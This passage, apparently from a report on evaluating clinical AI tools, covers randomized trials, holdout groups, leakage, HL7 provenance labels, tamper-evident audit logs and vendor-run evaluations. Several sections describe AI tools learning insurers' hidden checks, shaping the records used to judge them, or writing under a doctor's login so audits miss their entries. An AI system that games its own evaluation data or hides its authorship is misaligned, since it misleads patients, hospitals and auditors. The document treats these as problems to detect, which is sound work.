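Wennberg and colleagues conclude that insurers need clearer rules "tying coded severity to objective clinical indicators and treatment". That is understandable, but it would give vendors a reason to influence the data used to check the codes. Suppose insurers pay for postpartum anemia only when the patient was treated for it. A vendor could have its tool suggest the diagnosis only where a doctor has already ordered treatment, which would remove many unsupported codes. Or the tool could suggest iron tablets along with the diagnosis. Iron tablets are cheap, so doctors would probably agree, and soon nearly every coded patient would have a matching treatment, whether or not she needed it.

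A vendor that trains its tool on which claims insurers paid or refused will also teach it the insurers' checks, including unpublished ones.

Some signals remain more reliable than others under this pressure. A tool is unlikely to lead doctors to transfuse healthy women, because transfusions are expensive and risky, and it can't make death rates match the severity recorded in patients' charts. Evaluators can also keep several signals in reserve, change which ones they use from year to year, and send a random sample of charts to independent reviewers even when every check has passed. The random sample matters most because a tool can learn to satisfy any fixed rule about which records should agree, but it can't predict which charts will be reviewed.

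## Keeping comparison groups unexposed to the tool

A signal that an AI tool can't write to can still change for reasons unrelated to the tool. Suppose 50 patients die at a hospital in the year before it installs a tool and 40 in the year after. The count is correct, but flu was mild in the second year, and deaths also fell from 50 to 42 at a similar hospital without the tool. The tool may have prevented two deaths, or none. To find out, the evaluator needs patients whose care and records the tool hasn't affected.

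### When a correct prediction looks wrong

Evaluating a prediction tool also requires patients unexposed to the tool, because a correct warning can look wrong once staff act on it, as in the earlier sepsis example. Suppose a tool flags 100 patients as likely to return to the hospital within a month, and 40 of them would return if nobody intervened. Nurses phone all 100 and prevent 30 of those readmissions. Only 10 flagged patients return, so the flags appear to be right 10% of the time instead of 40%.

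Retraining the tool on these patients can harm later ones. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a score that estimates a pregnant woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. Doctors give aspirin to high-risk women, which lowers their risk. If statisticians later refit the score to those women's records, it will underestimate the risk for similar women, and doctors may leave them untreated.

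The proposed remedy is to withhold the score for a random group of patients and refit the score using only their data. Patients who received a high score but no treatment are not a substitute for this group, because doctors had reasons for not treating them.

### What each design protects

| Design | What stays unexposed | What leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Randomize patients | Control patients' own visits | Clinicians treat both groups and carry habits from one to the other |
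| Randomize clinicians | Clinicians without access | Handovers, shared records, advice from colleagues |
| Randomize clinics | Whole clinics | Patients and staff who move between clinics |
| Staggered rollout | Groups still waiting for the tool | The same routes, and by the end nobody is unexposed |
| Withheld group | A random share of patients while the tool is in use | Clinicians apply what they learned from the tool |
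| Temporary pause | Decisions made during the pause | Habits, diagnoses and notes from before it |
| Silent running | Patients whose clinicians can't see the output | Anything staff learn from the hidden output or from colleagues who see theirs |

Randomizing larger units reduces leakage but requires more patients. Patients of one clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so a trial that randomizes groups needs more patients than one that randomizes individuals, by a factor of

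1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of patients per group and r measures how alike they are. A trial in Kenya described below assumed a factor of 1.5 for about 90 patients per clinician, which implies an r of about 0.006. If its 16 clinics had been the groups instead, with about 600 patients each and the same r, the factor would have been about 4.4.

Hospitals find it awkward to pause a tool. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) point out in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* that a dedicated team often runs an established program, and the hospital would have to furlough those people or find them other work. A pause also doesn't remove the diagnoses the tool has already added to the record.

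A trial can use silent running as its control condition. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, did this with AI Consult, which uses a language model to check the clinician's entries during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). For the others, the software stored the signals without showing them, so the researchers could compare signals between the two groups.

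The comparison suggests that clinicians learned from the tool. Among those who saw the signals, the share of visits in which the first signal in any category was red fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Among those who didn't see them, it stayed at 45% to 50%. Some clinicians may only have learned to write notes that avoid a red signal. But if they also learned to avoid the mistakes, randomizing patients would have worked badly, because a clinician who saw signals for half of her patients would have treated the other half better too.

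### How the tool reaches the control group

Penda's later trial randomized clinicians, but the tool still reached some control patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers excluded 306 patients who had seen clinicians from both groups, which could happen at a shift change. A configuration error also briefly gave some control clinicians access to the tool, affecting 45 visits. Clinicians from both groups shared buildings, and the researchers couldn't stop them from discussing cases.

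Habits can also spread between colleagues. In the earlier study, one clinician said the tool had improved the users' notes, with a "ripple effect on non users of AI". The note lengths are consistent with this. Over 11 weeks, the typical control note grew from about 400 characters to 490, while notes by clinicians with the tool grew from 500 to 600. Something else could have lengthened everyone's notes, but comparing only the final lengths, which differed by 110 characters, might understate the tool's effect.

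Shared records can also expose the control group to the tool, but more slowly. Suppose a scribe picks up a mention of mild heart failure in January, and the doctor adds it to the patient's problem list. In March, the patient sees a doctor in the control group, who copies the list into her note. The patient now looks sicker in the control group's data because of the tool. If this happens often, expected deaths rise in both groups, and the comparison hides the change in coding that the evaluator was looking for.

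The arithmetic of leakage is simple if exposed controls get the tool's full effect. With c as the share of controls exposed,

observed effect = (1 − c) × true effect.

If the tool lowers complications by 5 percentage points and 30% of controls are exposed to it, the trial will show a reduction of 3.5 points. It will also need about twice as many patients to detect the effect, because the required number is proportional to 1/(1 − c)², where c is the fraction of controls exposed, and 1/0.7² is about 2.

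The group that is supposed to use the tool may not always use it. If a share e of that group is exposed, then

observed effect = (e − c) × true effect.

If the tool is used for 80% of patients in the intervention group and 30% in the comparison group, a 5-point effect shrinks to 2.5 points. An evaluator who has measured both shares can estimate the original effect by dividing the observed effect by the difference between the shares, provided that the tool helps exposed patients equally in both groups and doesn't affect anyone else. Dropping the exposed controls is riskier because they may differ from the remaining controls. For example, patients exposed through a second clinician may have more complicated illnesses than those who see only one.

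Leakage makes a tool's benefits and harms look smaller by the same proportion. Researchers often call it a conservative error because it understates benefits, but it also makes a trial with heavy leakage poor evidence that a tool is safe.

### How many patients to withhold

Withholding a risk score from too few patients makes the refitted score inaccurate for everyone else. Withholding it from too many deprives them of its benefit for little gain in accuracy. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues express the trade-off as

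total cost = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

Here N is the size of the whole population and n is the number of patients withheld from the score. The average cost is k₁ for a patient without the score and k₂(n) for a patient whose doctor uses a score built from data on the n withheld patients. As n grows, k₂(n) falls quickly at first and then levels off, so the total cost has a minimum.

For the pre-eclampsia score, the researchers assumed 400,000 pregnancies over five years and looked for the size of withheld group that would minimize the expected number of cases. The best size was 10,271 women, or about 2.6%. A second method gave 13,313, but the expected totals were almost the same (8,172 cases and 8,164), so the exact number matters little. The researchers didn't have the original patient data, so they used synthetic data designed to resemble it. They advise erring on the large side, because expected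 cases rise faster when the group is too small than when it is too large. Under a common assumption about how accuracy improves with data, the best size grows with the square root of the population, so a population four times as large needs only twice as many withheld patients.

A group chosen this way may be too small to show that the score helps patients. The paper's inputs imply that the score prevents at most about three cases per 1,000 women. A comparison of 10,271 women without the score to everyone else would then have at best about an even chance of detecting the benefit. A hospital that wants to evaluate a tool as well as retrain it should calculate the group size needed for each purpose and use the larger.

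### Scoring a model with both groups

A hospital can evaluate a prediction model without bias using only a trial's control group, but this discards the data from everyone who received the intervention, often half the total or more. In a November 2025 preprint, Chen and colleagues propose a way to use that data too.

They use the sepsis studies' ranking score, on which 0.5 is no better than guessing. Suppose a trial randomly assigns half its patients to receive phone calls after discharge, and the calls help only the patients the model flagged.

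| | Flagged patients readmitted | Other patients readmitted | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calls | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.70 |
| Calls | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.50 |

Averaging the two scores gives 0.60, although the model is the same in both rows and its true score is 0.70. The error is largest for a model that ranks highest the patients whom the intervention helps most. Averaging would lower the score of a worse model less if that model flags patients whom calls don't help, so the hospital might choose it by mistake.

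Chen and colleagues correct the second row by estimating, in two ways, what would have happened without the calls. The first uses the control group to estimate each patient's risk. Flagged patients had a 40% chance of readmission without a call, so each flagged patient in the second row counts as 0.4 of a readmitted patient and 0.6 of a patient who stayed home. Each unflagged patient counts as 0.1 and 0.9. This restores the score of 0.70. The second starts from the actual outcomes and reverses the estimated effect of the calls, here by adding back the 30 readmissions they prevented. The method averages these two estimates, then combines the result with the control group's score, weighting each by the size of its group.

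In practice, a model has to estimate the risks and effects from many patient characteristics, and the accuracy of the result depends on those estimates. Chen and colleagues tested the method on a 1,518-patient trial of follow-up calls at the University of Michigan's medical center, asking whether Epic's readmission model was better than LACE, a simpler index the hospital already used. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference, they needed more than 1,000 trial patients using controls alone, but about 200 with reweighting.

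That fivefold saving is weak evidence of accuracy, because a method can detect differences more often without being more accurate. The biased average also needed fewer patients than the control-only method, only about 500. A second dataset provides better evidence. Laboratory tests had shown how each patient's infection would respond to two antibiotics, so the researchers knew both outcomes for every patient and could check the rankings against the truth. Reweighting ranked models more accurately than using controls alone in samples of up to 1,000.

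The method measures only how well a model predicts. To find out whether using the model helps patients, the hospital has to compare readmissions between patients whose staff saw the predictions and patients whose staff didn't. Reweighting also can't correct an outcome that was recorded wrongly. If a tool writes the diagnosis that counts as the event, the method will accurately estimate how well the model predicts the tool's entries, even if those entries are wrong.

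### The randomized scribe trials

Many studies of AI scribes compare doctors who chose to adopt one with doctors who didn't, as the UCSF study did. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a larger study that compared more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians at the same institutions. Two trials published in *NEJM AI* in 2025 randomized clinicians instead.

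In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to use Microsoft's scribe, a scribe called Nabla, or no scribe for two months. The main outcome was time spent writing notes, measured from computer logs. Compared with the control group, this time fell by 9.5% with Nabla and didn't clearly change with Microsoft's scribe.

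Doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits. If it saved no time in the others, the dilution formula implies a saving of roughly a third in the visits where they used it. A scribe can change what the log captures even though it doesn't write the log. If a doctor reviews a draft in the scribe's own app before sending it to the health record, the log may not record that time.

The trial's other outcomes came from surveys. Doctors with either scribe reported less burnout, but they knew which group they were in, and some may have reported feeling better because they expected to. They also reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". The trial's main and secondary outcomes did not include patients' health. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the researchers want longer studies of quality, costs and patients' experience.

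The other trial, at the University of Wisconsin, used a staggered rollout. 2 Minute Medicine's *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers* reports that the trial randomly assigned 66 practitioners to three waves, which started using Abridge's scribe six weeks apart. According to the review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, burnout fell by 0.44 points (on a scale of 1 to 5) and documentation time fell by about 20 minutes a day, but professional fulfillment didn't clearly improve.

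The Wisconsin team also reported an outcome measured from notes that the scribe helps write. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), a presentation of the results, reports that notes drafted with the scribe scored 6.87 out of 10 for how well they matched the final billing diagnoses, compared with 5.94 for other notes. A higher score means that the note supports the bill better, which is useful to the hospital, but the score doesn't measure the patient's condition. The comparison also grouped notes by whether the practitioner had used the scribe, so it lacks the protection of random assignment.

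Preparations for the trial had already shown that such a score can change easily. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025) reports that a change to a note template cut the accuracy of diagnosis documentation from 79% to 35%. Accuracy recovered after staff redesigned the template and retrained users, and nothing suggests that patients' health changed in the meantime.

Staggered rollouts of AI tools have two further problems. The vendor can update the scribe without notice, so the last wave may start with a different product from the first. Afshar and Baumann therefore watched for sudden shifts in how long notes took and how often practitioners used the tool. The unexposed group also disappears, because everyone in the trial had the scribe by the end. The health system has since given it to 556 clinicians and plans to reach 800, so it would be hard to find a local comparison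 group now for an outcome that takes a year to measure.

### Better notes, uncertain benefit to patients

The two Penda studies tested nearly the same tool in the same network, and their results depend strongly on who supplied the data. OpenAI funded the first study, which covered 39,849 visits. In that study, 108 doctors rated a sample of notes without knowing which clinicians had the tool, and they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult.

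Hiding the group from the raters prevented favoritism, but the raters were still reading notes that the tool had prompted clinicians to expand. If a note doesn't mention chest pain, a rater can't tell whether the clinician forgot to ask or forgot to write down the answer. The largest reduction, 32%, was in history-taking and examination errors, where this problem is most serious. Treatment errors are better evidence because a prescription is part of care, but raters still judged it against the written diagnosis.

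When OpenAI's models rated the notes instead, the measured reduction in treatment errors was larger, at 19% to 22%. Korom and colleagues suggest Goodhart's law as a possible reason, since a language model had also been checking the notes during the visits. Clinicians may have learned to write notes that such models rate highly.

Penda also phoned patients eight days after the visit. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the control group weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients didn't respond.

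The later trial, by Agweyu and colleagues, used patients' outcomes as its main measure. It enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinicians in 2025. Research assistants who didn't know which group each patient was in phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. Doctors then judged which patients had experienced treatment failure, such as unresolved symptoms that brought them back or an unplanned trip to a hospital. The tool couldn't write the patients' answers, and few patients were lost to follow-up.

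Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups, and one had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the control group. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the adjusted result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which could mislead readers because the raw count was slightly higher with AI.

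Expert raters again preferred the AI group's notes, and the odds that they judged a recorded diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher for that group. This is compatible with the main result, because the tool may have improved care slightly, with too few treatment failures to detect the improvement, or it may have improved the notes much more than the care. The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR, which produced the Michigan Public story, that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

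After adjustment, spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents per patient lower with the tool, while the language model cost 4 cents per patient. The lower spending may reflect a real change in care, since a clinician can't reduce it by writing a longer note. But the researchers chose this analysis after the trial and compared several types of drugs, so the result needs confirmation.

### Is it ethical to withhold a useful tool?

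The strongest argument against withholding AI Consult is a death in the first Penda study. A young adult in the control group came in with chest pain and a fast heart rate. The software, running silently, produced several red signals about the heart and lungs that the clinician never saw. Reviewers thought that following those signals might have prevented the lapse in care. They reached the same conclusion about two other control patients, out of five with safety reports.

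These cases are painful, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. About 40% of control visits ended with a red signal still in place, so we would expect red signals before roughly two in five bad outcomes. An infant in the group with access to the tool also died after red signals, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. The later trial, which had far better outcome data, couldn't establish that showing the signals helped patients. Before a trial, nobody knows whether the control group is missing a benefit.

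That reply is weaker once a tool has proved useful. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that withholding a risk score from some patients can still be justified, because otherwise the score becomes less accurate for everyone as the population changes. In their example, the paper's inputs imply roughly 15 to 35 extra cases of pre-eclampsia among the women who go without the score, out of more than 8,000 cases in the whole population. The argument depends on there being no other way to keep the score accurate. It also requires a few patients to bear a risk for the benefit of later ones. They accept that withholding is ruled out where going without the score is unacceptable for even one patient, and think it is easier to defend for conditions such as tooth decay.

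A hospital can reduce what the control group loses by going without the tool. If it can't train everyone at once, it can choose the first clinicians by lottery, and the rest will wait no longer than they would in an ordinary rollout. In a silent trial, a doctor outside the clinic could review the most serious hidden signals and step in when necessary. Patients for whom the doctor stepped in would count as exposed, but this would dilute the comparison only slightly if it happened rarely. The later Penda trial also had an independent safety board, which reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial.

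The objection is much weaker for tools that only draft notes or suggest billing codes, because patients lose little if their doctor gets one six months later. These tools also have the most direct access to the record, so hospitals have the least excuse for introducing them without a control group.

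## Audit logs and provenance records

In the later Penda trial, a configuration error briefly gave some control clinicians access to the AI tool. Evaluators need records of what the software did so they can detect this kind of unintended access and distinguish a tool's entries from everyone else's.

Hospitals can keep both audit logs and provenance records. An audit log stays in one system and lists events there, such as "10:40, Dr. Lee's account added heart failure to patient 217's chart". A provenance record is attached to a piece of data and names the people and software that produced it. If the hospital sends the diagnosis to an insurer, the provenance record can go with it.

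Suppose an AI scribe drafted that diagnosis and Dr. Lee approved it. An auditor should be able to answer five questions about it.

| Question | Audit log | Provenance record |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI write it? | Only if the tool has its own account | Yes, if the software declares it |
| Which version of the tool? | Only if the log stores version numbers | Yes, if the software fills in that field |
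| From what input? | At best, which records the tool opened | Yes, if it lists the sources |
| What did the clinician change? | Only if the system keeps both the draft and the final text | Usually only who reviewed it |
| Did software prompt the entry? | Only if the system logs prompts | Not normally |

Most of the ifs in the table depend on how the hospital and its vendors set up their systems.

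### How the HL7 guide works

HL7's draft standard, *AI Transparency on FHIR*, sets out how to record AI's part in producing health data. FHIR is HL7's format for exchanging health data. It represents each test result, diagnosis or care plan as a separate item called a resource.

Software that follows the guide first labels the resource with the code AIAST, short for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". The code is in the same place in every resource, so any program can check for it. It means that AI produced or altered at least part of the resource, but according to HL7, it doesn't show how much, or whether a clinician reviewed the output. Software can also label a single element, such as the conclusion of a diagnostic report.

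If the hospital wants more detail, the software creates a provenance record that links the resource to the AI system, the data it used and the people involved. The record can also link to the instructions the model received and to a model card, which describes how developers built and trained the model.

Earlier drafts let developers choose between the label and the provenance record. HL7 made the label compulsory after the ballot, in which its members voted and commented on the draft. John Moehrke, who works on the guide, had come to favor that change by August. According to Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026), an account of a developers' meeting, he argued that without a label, software always has to search for a provenance record.

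A compulsory label makes AI's involvement in a note easier to find, but becomes less informative as AI use spreads. A note gets the same label whether software corrected one word or drafted all of it. In a hospital where AI scribes contribute to 95% of notes, the label hardly narrows the search. Labeling individual elements doesn't help much either if the system stores the whole note as one block of text.

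HL7 does not appear to have formally published the first trial-use version yet. HL7's *Package Versions* (2025) lists only the ballot version, from December 2025. By November 2026 the working copy was numbered 1.0.0, but HL7 still marked it "not an authorized publication".

At least one product already uses the guide. Malte Sussdorff, a software engineer, told the August meeting that his team's product was running in two German practices with about ten doctors. It transcribes the doctor's speech and disguises the patient's identity, then a language model proposes entries. Once the doctor approves an entry, the product saves it with a provenance record. Sussdorff said that adding the guide took about an hour of planning with an AI agent and a day of programming. His experience suggests that the basic work doesn't take long, although a large hospital with dozens of connected systems would need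 much more time.

### One provenance record, field by field

HL7 provides a sample record, from the ballot stage, for an AI system that interpreted a test result and wrote a care plan.

| Field | What the sample contains |
|---|---|
| Target | The interpretation of one test result, and a whole care plan |
| Occurred, recorded | Midnight on October 1, 2023, for both |
| Policy | A link to a policy on AI decision support |
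| Reason | Treatment, plus the AIAST code |
| Author | A large language model from a fictional company, Acme Devices |
| Verifier | A clinician |
| Sources | A summary of the patient's record and a laboratory result |
| Derivation | A standard plan that the AI worked from |
| Quotation | The instructions given to the model, with the clinician as their author |

The target field is the most useful one for an evaluator. It shows that the AI wrote only the interpretation of the test result, such as "high", and not the measured value. An evaluator could therefore discard the interpretation and keep the number.

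The sample's description of the model doesn't include a version number, although the guide has a field for one. The verifier field shows who checked the output but not what she changed. An auditor would need the original draft to find that out, and the sample doesn't link to it.

Two other samples contain errors that a real system could also make. In HL7's blood culture sample, the software recorded the AI's work in June 2016, almost a year before that work began. HL7 describes the sample mentioned earlier, in which AI copies laboratory results from a PDF, as "verified by a human", but the record lists only the AI. The samples use invented data, but an auditor could check real records for impossible dates and for entries without a reviewer.

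HL7's guide relies on software to declare whether AI was involved when it saves data. Detecting undeclared AI is outside the guide's scope, so an auditor can't easily tell when a label is missing.

### How the trail breaks

Labels can disappear when data move. The guide doesn't yet cover CDA or v2, two other HL7 formats, so a hospital that converts a labeled diagnosis to either format may drop the label. A doctor who copies a paragraph from a labeled note into a new one may also create an unlabeled copy.

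Losing a few labels can spoil a calculation. Say an evaluator wants to recalculate a hospital's death ratio without the diagnoses that AI wrote, and does so by deleting every labeled entry. A diagnosis that appears in five entries will stay in the calculation if even one of the five has lost its label. If each entry has a 90% chance of keeping its label, independently of the others, all five keep it with probability

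0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

The evaluator would therefore fail to remove 41% of these diagnoses. Classifying each diagnosis by its earliest entry and treating later entries as copies would reduce that share to 10%.

Microsoft keeps draft content from its AI scribe for up to 90 days, so a hospital that evaluates the scribe after a year needs its own copies. It could keep the draft and the signed note for a random sample of visits to limit how much sensitive text it stores.

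If an AI scribe saves its work through a doctor's login, the audit log will list the doctor as the author of everything the scribe wrote. A provenance record could identify the scribe as the author, but only if the scribe's software creates one.

Several AI tools may also contribute to the same entry. One might transcribe a conversation, another extract the diagnoses and a third fill in a form. Gino Canessa, a Microsoft engineer at the August meeting, pointed out that each step would need its own provenance record. Moehrke acknowledged that the guide didn't address such chains. Sussdorff's product already saves the transcript separately with its own record, so an auditor can tell whether an error began in the transcription or later.

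### Why prompts need their own log

An AI clinical tool might show Dr. Lee the message "Consider heart failure" at 10:02. She closes it, and at 10:40 she types "heart failure" in her note. The log correctly lists her as the author, and the note has no AI label because she wrote the words herself, but the message may be the reason she wrote them.

The guide's wording might cover this case, since HL7 requires a label on any resource "influenced by AI in any way". But to apply the label, the software that saves her note would need a record of a message she closed 38 minutes earlier, possibly in another company's program.

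The hospital therefore has to log each prompt as a separate event. Each entry should include the patient, the clinician, the time, the exact wording, the tool's version and the clinician's response. The log should also include prompts that clinicians dismissed or never opened. An evaluator can then list the diagnoses that clinicians recorded within, say, a day of a prompt about the same condition.

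A match in time between a prompt and a diagnosis doesn't show that the prompt caused the diagnosis. As with documentation queries, the hospital can test for this effect by withholding routine prompts from a random share of patients, provided that the log also records the withheld prompts.

### Permissions that an auditor can check

Each AI tool should write everything under its own account, with the approving clinician recorded in a separate field. A hospital with two AI scribes needs two accounts, or the log won't show which scribe made an entry.

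The evaluation data should be in a separate, append-only store where the tools have no permission to write. A single account copies in new data each night but can't change or delete what is already there, and evaluators can only read. When a laboratory corrects a result, the new version is added beside the old one.

These permissions stop a tool from altering data in the store, but they don't stop it from influencing the data before it gets there. If a scribe writes a false diagnosis at noon, the copying account will add it to the store at midnight. Where possible, the hospital should fill the store from the laboratory system, the monitor server and insurers' claims, without going through the EHR.

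The vendor shouldn't have sole custody of the logs. If the tool runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor may have the only record of which prompts clinicians saw. The hospital should receive a copy of each log entry as the event happens, before anyone knows what the evaluation will find.

### A hash chain with three entries

An administrator with enough authority may be able to switch off append-only storage. A hash chain lets an outsider detect changes made afterwards. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and in a chain each code depends on both the new entry and the code before it:

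codeᵢ = H(codeᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ).

A toy version of the chain computes each code by multiplying the previous code by 7, adding the new blood pressure reading and keeping the last two digits. The chain starts from 0, and someone later changes the first reading from 152 to 132.

| Entry | Reading | Original code | Code after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152, later 132 | 52 | 32 |
| 2 | 138 | 02 | 62 |
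| 3 | 146 | 60 | 80 |

Changing the first reading changes every code after it, so the chain now ends in 80 instead of 60.

The toy function is easy to defeat, because changing 152 to 252 would leave all three codes the same. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which is designed to make it impractical to find a second text with the same code.

A person who controls the whole log could still change a reading and recalculate every later code. To detect this, the hospital can send the latest code and the number of entries to an outside auditor each night. If the auditor received a code of 60 after three entries and the hospital's log now has 80 at that point, someone has altered the log.

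The chain can't show that the entries were true or complete when they were written. If the scribe used Dr. Lee's login, the chain will protect an entry with the wrong author.

### A query that should return nothing

An auditor can check the separation by searching the evaluation store's log for changes that nobody should have made. The names below are invented, but most databases can run a similar query.

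```sql
SELECT time, account, action, record_id
FROM audit_log
WHERE store = 'evaluation'
  AND (action IN ('update', 'delete', 'grant_write')
       OR (action = 'create' AND account <> 'nightly_copy'));
```

The query lists every change or deletion, every new grant of write permission, and every entry from an account other than the copying account. The list is empty if the hospital has followed the design. A row containing the scribe's account would mean the scribe had written to the data used to evaluate it.

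The list would also be empty if someone had switched logging off. The auditor should therefore have a test account attempt a forbidden change, and confirm that the log shows the attempt even if the system blocked it. The query above lists only completed changes, so the auditor has to search for blocked attempts separately.

To find entries written by tools that use a clinician's account, the auditor could instead look for entries saved while the clinician wasn't logged in at any device, or for 300 words that appeared within a second. Pasted text would also match the second pattern, so these results are only a list of entries to investigate.

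### Testing whether the log is complete

Researchers often use EHR logs to measure how clinicians spend their time, as the UCLA scribe trial did. A log that is adequate for that purpose may still be unreliable for determining who wrote what.

A hospital can test its log by having staff carry out 200 scripted actions on fictional patients, such as accepting drafts, dismissing prompts and copying notes, and then comparing the script with the log. If the log contains 190 of the actions and records the right author for 171 of those, it is 95% complete, but only about 86% of the 200 actions are recorded correctly. Even a perfect result on 200 actions would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.5%. The hospital should repeat the test after each major software update.

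The script should include the cases most likely to fail, such as an AI draft that a doctor signs unchanged or a diagnosis typed after she dismisses a prompt. A test of ordinary logins would probably produce a high score but reveal little about AI.

### What US rules require

The main federal rule on logs is the Security Rule of HIPAA, the US health privacy law. It requires hospitals to have some means of recording and examining activity in systems that hold electronic health information. It doesn't specify which events to record and has no separate requirement for AI.

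The government proposed a major revision of the Security Rule in January 2025, but the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) reports that the government has delayed the final version until July 2027. Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) explains that this date is only a planning estimate and that hospitals must follow the existing rule in the meantime.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets more detailed requirements through its certification program for EHR software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on it to take part in Medicare's interoperability programs. The criteria cover which events the software logs, whether the log resists tampering, and whether users can produce audit reports. ONC's *Overview and Key Dates* (2024) also requires synchronized clocks for these functions,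 which helps an auditor put events from different systems in order.

In December 2025 the government proposed a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, that would have removed 34 of the program's 60 criteria. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Overview* (2026) lists the tamper-resistance, audit report and access control criteria among those to be removed. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* describes this as a notable shift, because the privacy and security criteria had long served as a baseline check on certified products.

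The final rule, issued on October 26, 2026, is much narrower. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that it removes 14 criteria and revises seven. According to *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter article, the rule keeps every privacy and security requirement, which would include those for audit logs. Most of the rule takes effect on December 27, 2026, and some parts on January 1, 2027.

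HTI-5 removes the program's main disclosure requirements for AI. Starting in January 2025, developers of certified software had to give users 31 pieces of information about any predictive tool it included, such as one that warns of sepsis. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that these included who built and paid for the tool, what data it learned from, how well it performed and how its developer would monitor it.

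That information described the tool rather than individual entries in the record, so an auditor could not have used it to identify which diagnoses the tool had suggested. It could still have helped an evaluator learn what the tool was for and how its developer had tested it. HL7's provenance records can link to a model card with similar details, but developers now have less reason to write one.

ONC defends the cuts by saying they give developers more time for what hospitals and doctors need. The final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), also sets out plans for FHIR connections that "move beyond read-only interactions". More outside programs could then write to patients' records. Hospitals that want to know which entries came from those programs will have to require separate accounts and AI labels in their contracts.

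## Who runs the evaluation: vendors, hospitals and insurers

A hospital can give each AI tool its own account, keep complete logs and still get a misleading evaluation if the evaluation measures the wrong things. The company that sells the tool sometimes chooses what to measure.

### Five choices behind a dashboard

Suppose a vendor sells a hospital an AI scribe and a dashboard that shows how well the scribe works. The vendor makes at least five choices when building the dashboard, and could make each one in a way that favors the scribe.

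| Choice | A version that favors the scribe |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Doctors' satisfaction, not errors in signed notes |
| Time window | The first three months, while extra trainers are on site |
| Eligible users | Doctors who use the scribe in at least half of their visits |
| Exclusions | Leave out visits where the doctor threw away the draft |
| Publication | Only hospitals with good results |

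Most of these choices are defensible. Counting only regular users, for example, shows what the scribe does for people who use it. But doctors who found it unhelpful may have stopped using it, and then the dashboard leaves them out.

Selective publication can make an ineffective tool look effective. Suppose a scribe saves no time at any of 20 hospitals, but the measured change in note-writing time varies between them by chance, with a standard deviation of 5%. On average, the three best results will show a saving of about 7%. The vendor can publish only those three as case studies and report every figure correctly.

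Abridge reported a 75% increase in note quality at Sharp HealthCare in a Business Wire press release. The figure comes from a survey conducted before and after clinicians started using its scribe, so it presumably reflects their own opinions.

### Practice Fusion: payment for an alert

In January 2020 Practice Fusion, which made EHR software, agreed to pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the company admitted asking a major opioid maker for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The opioid maker's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it.

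The settlement also covered 13 other arrangements with drug companies, but Practice Fusion did not admit to those. The government alleged that drug companies helped choose the guidelines behind alerts, set the conditions that triggered them and sometimes drafted the wording. The department says doctors wrote "numerous prescriptions" after seeing the sponsored alerts, but it does not estimate how many they would have written anyway.

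Independent data alone would not have exposed this scheme. When a patient collects an opioid, her care has actually changed, so pharmacy records would have accurately shown the alert having the effect its sponsor wanted. Someone with no stake in sales also has to decide whether more prescriptions are a good result.

The settlement required Practice Fusion to hire an independent organization to approve any sponsored alert before doctors saw it. The company also had to publish documents about its conduct, and *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Vermont, links to a site with more than 400 of them. Prior approval is the more useful remedy because the documents came out only after doctors had been receiving sponsored alerts for years.

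In the same case, the government also alleged that Practice Fusion hid from its certifier that some versions of the software couldn't export a standard set of patient summaries, and that it later disabled the feature and made customers ask for exports. A clinic that has to ask its vendor for its own data will struggle to check the vendor's claims.

### Epic: the same model, several scores

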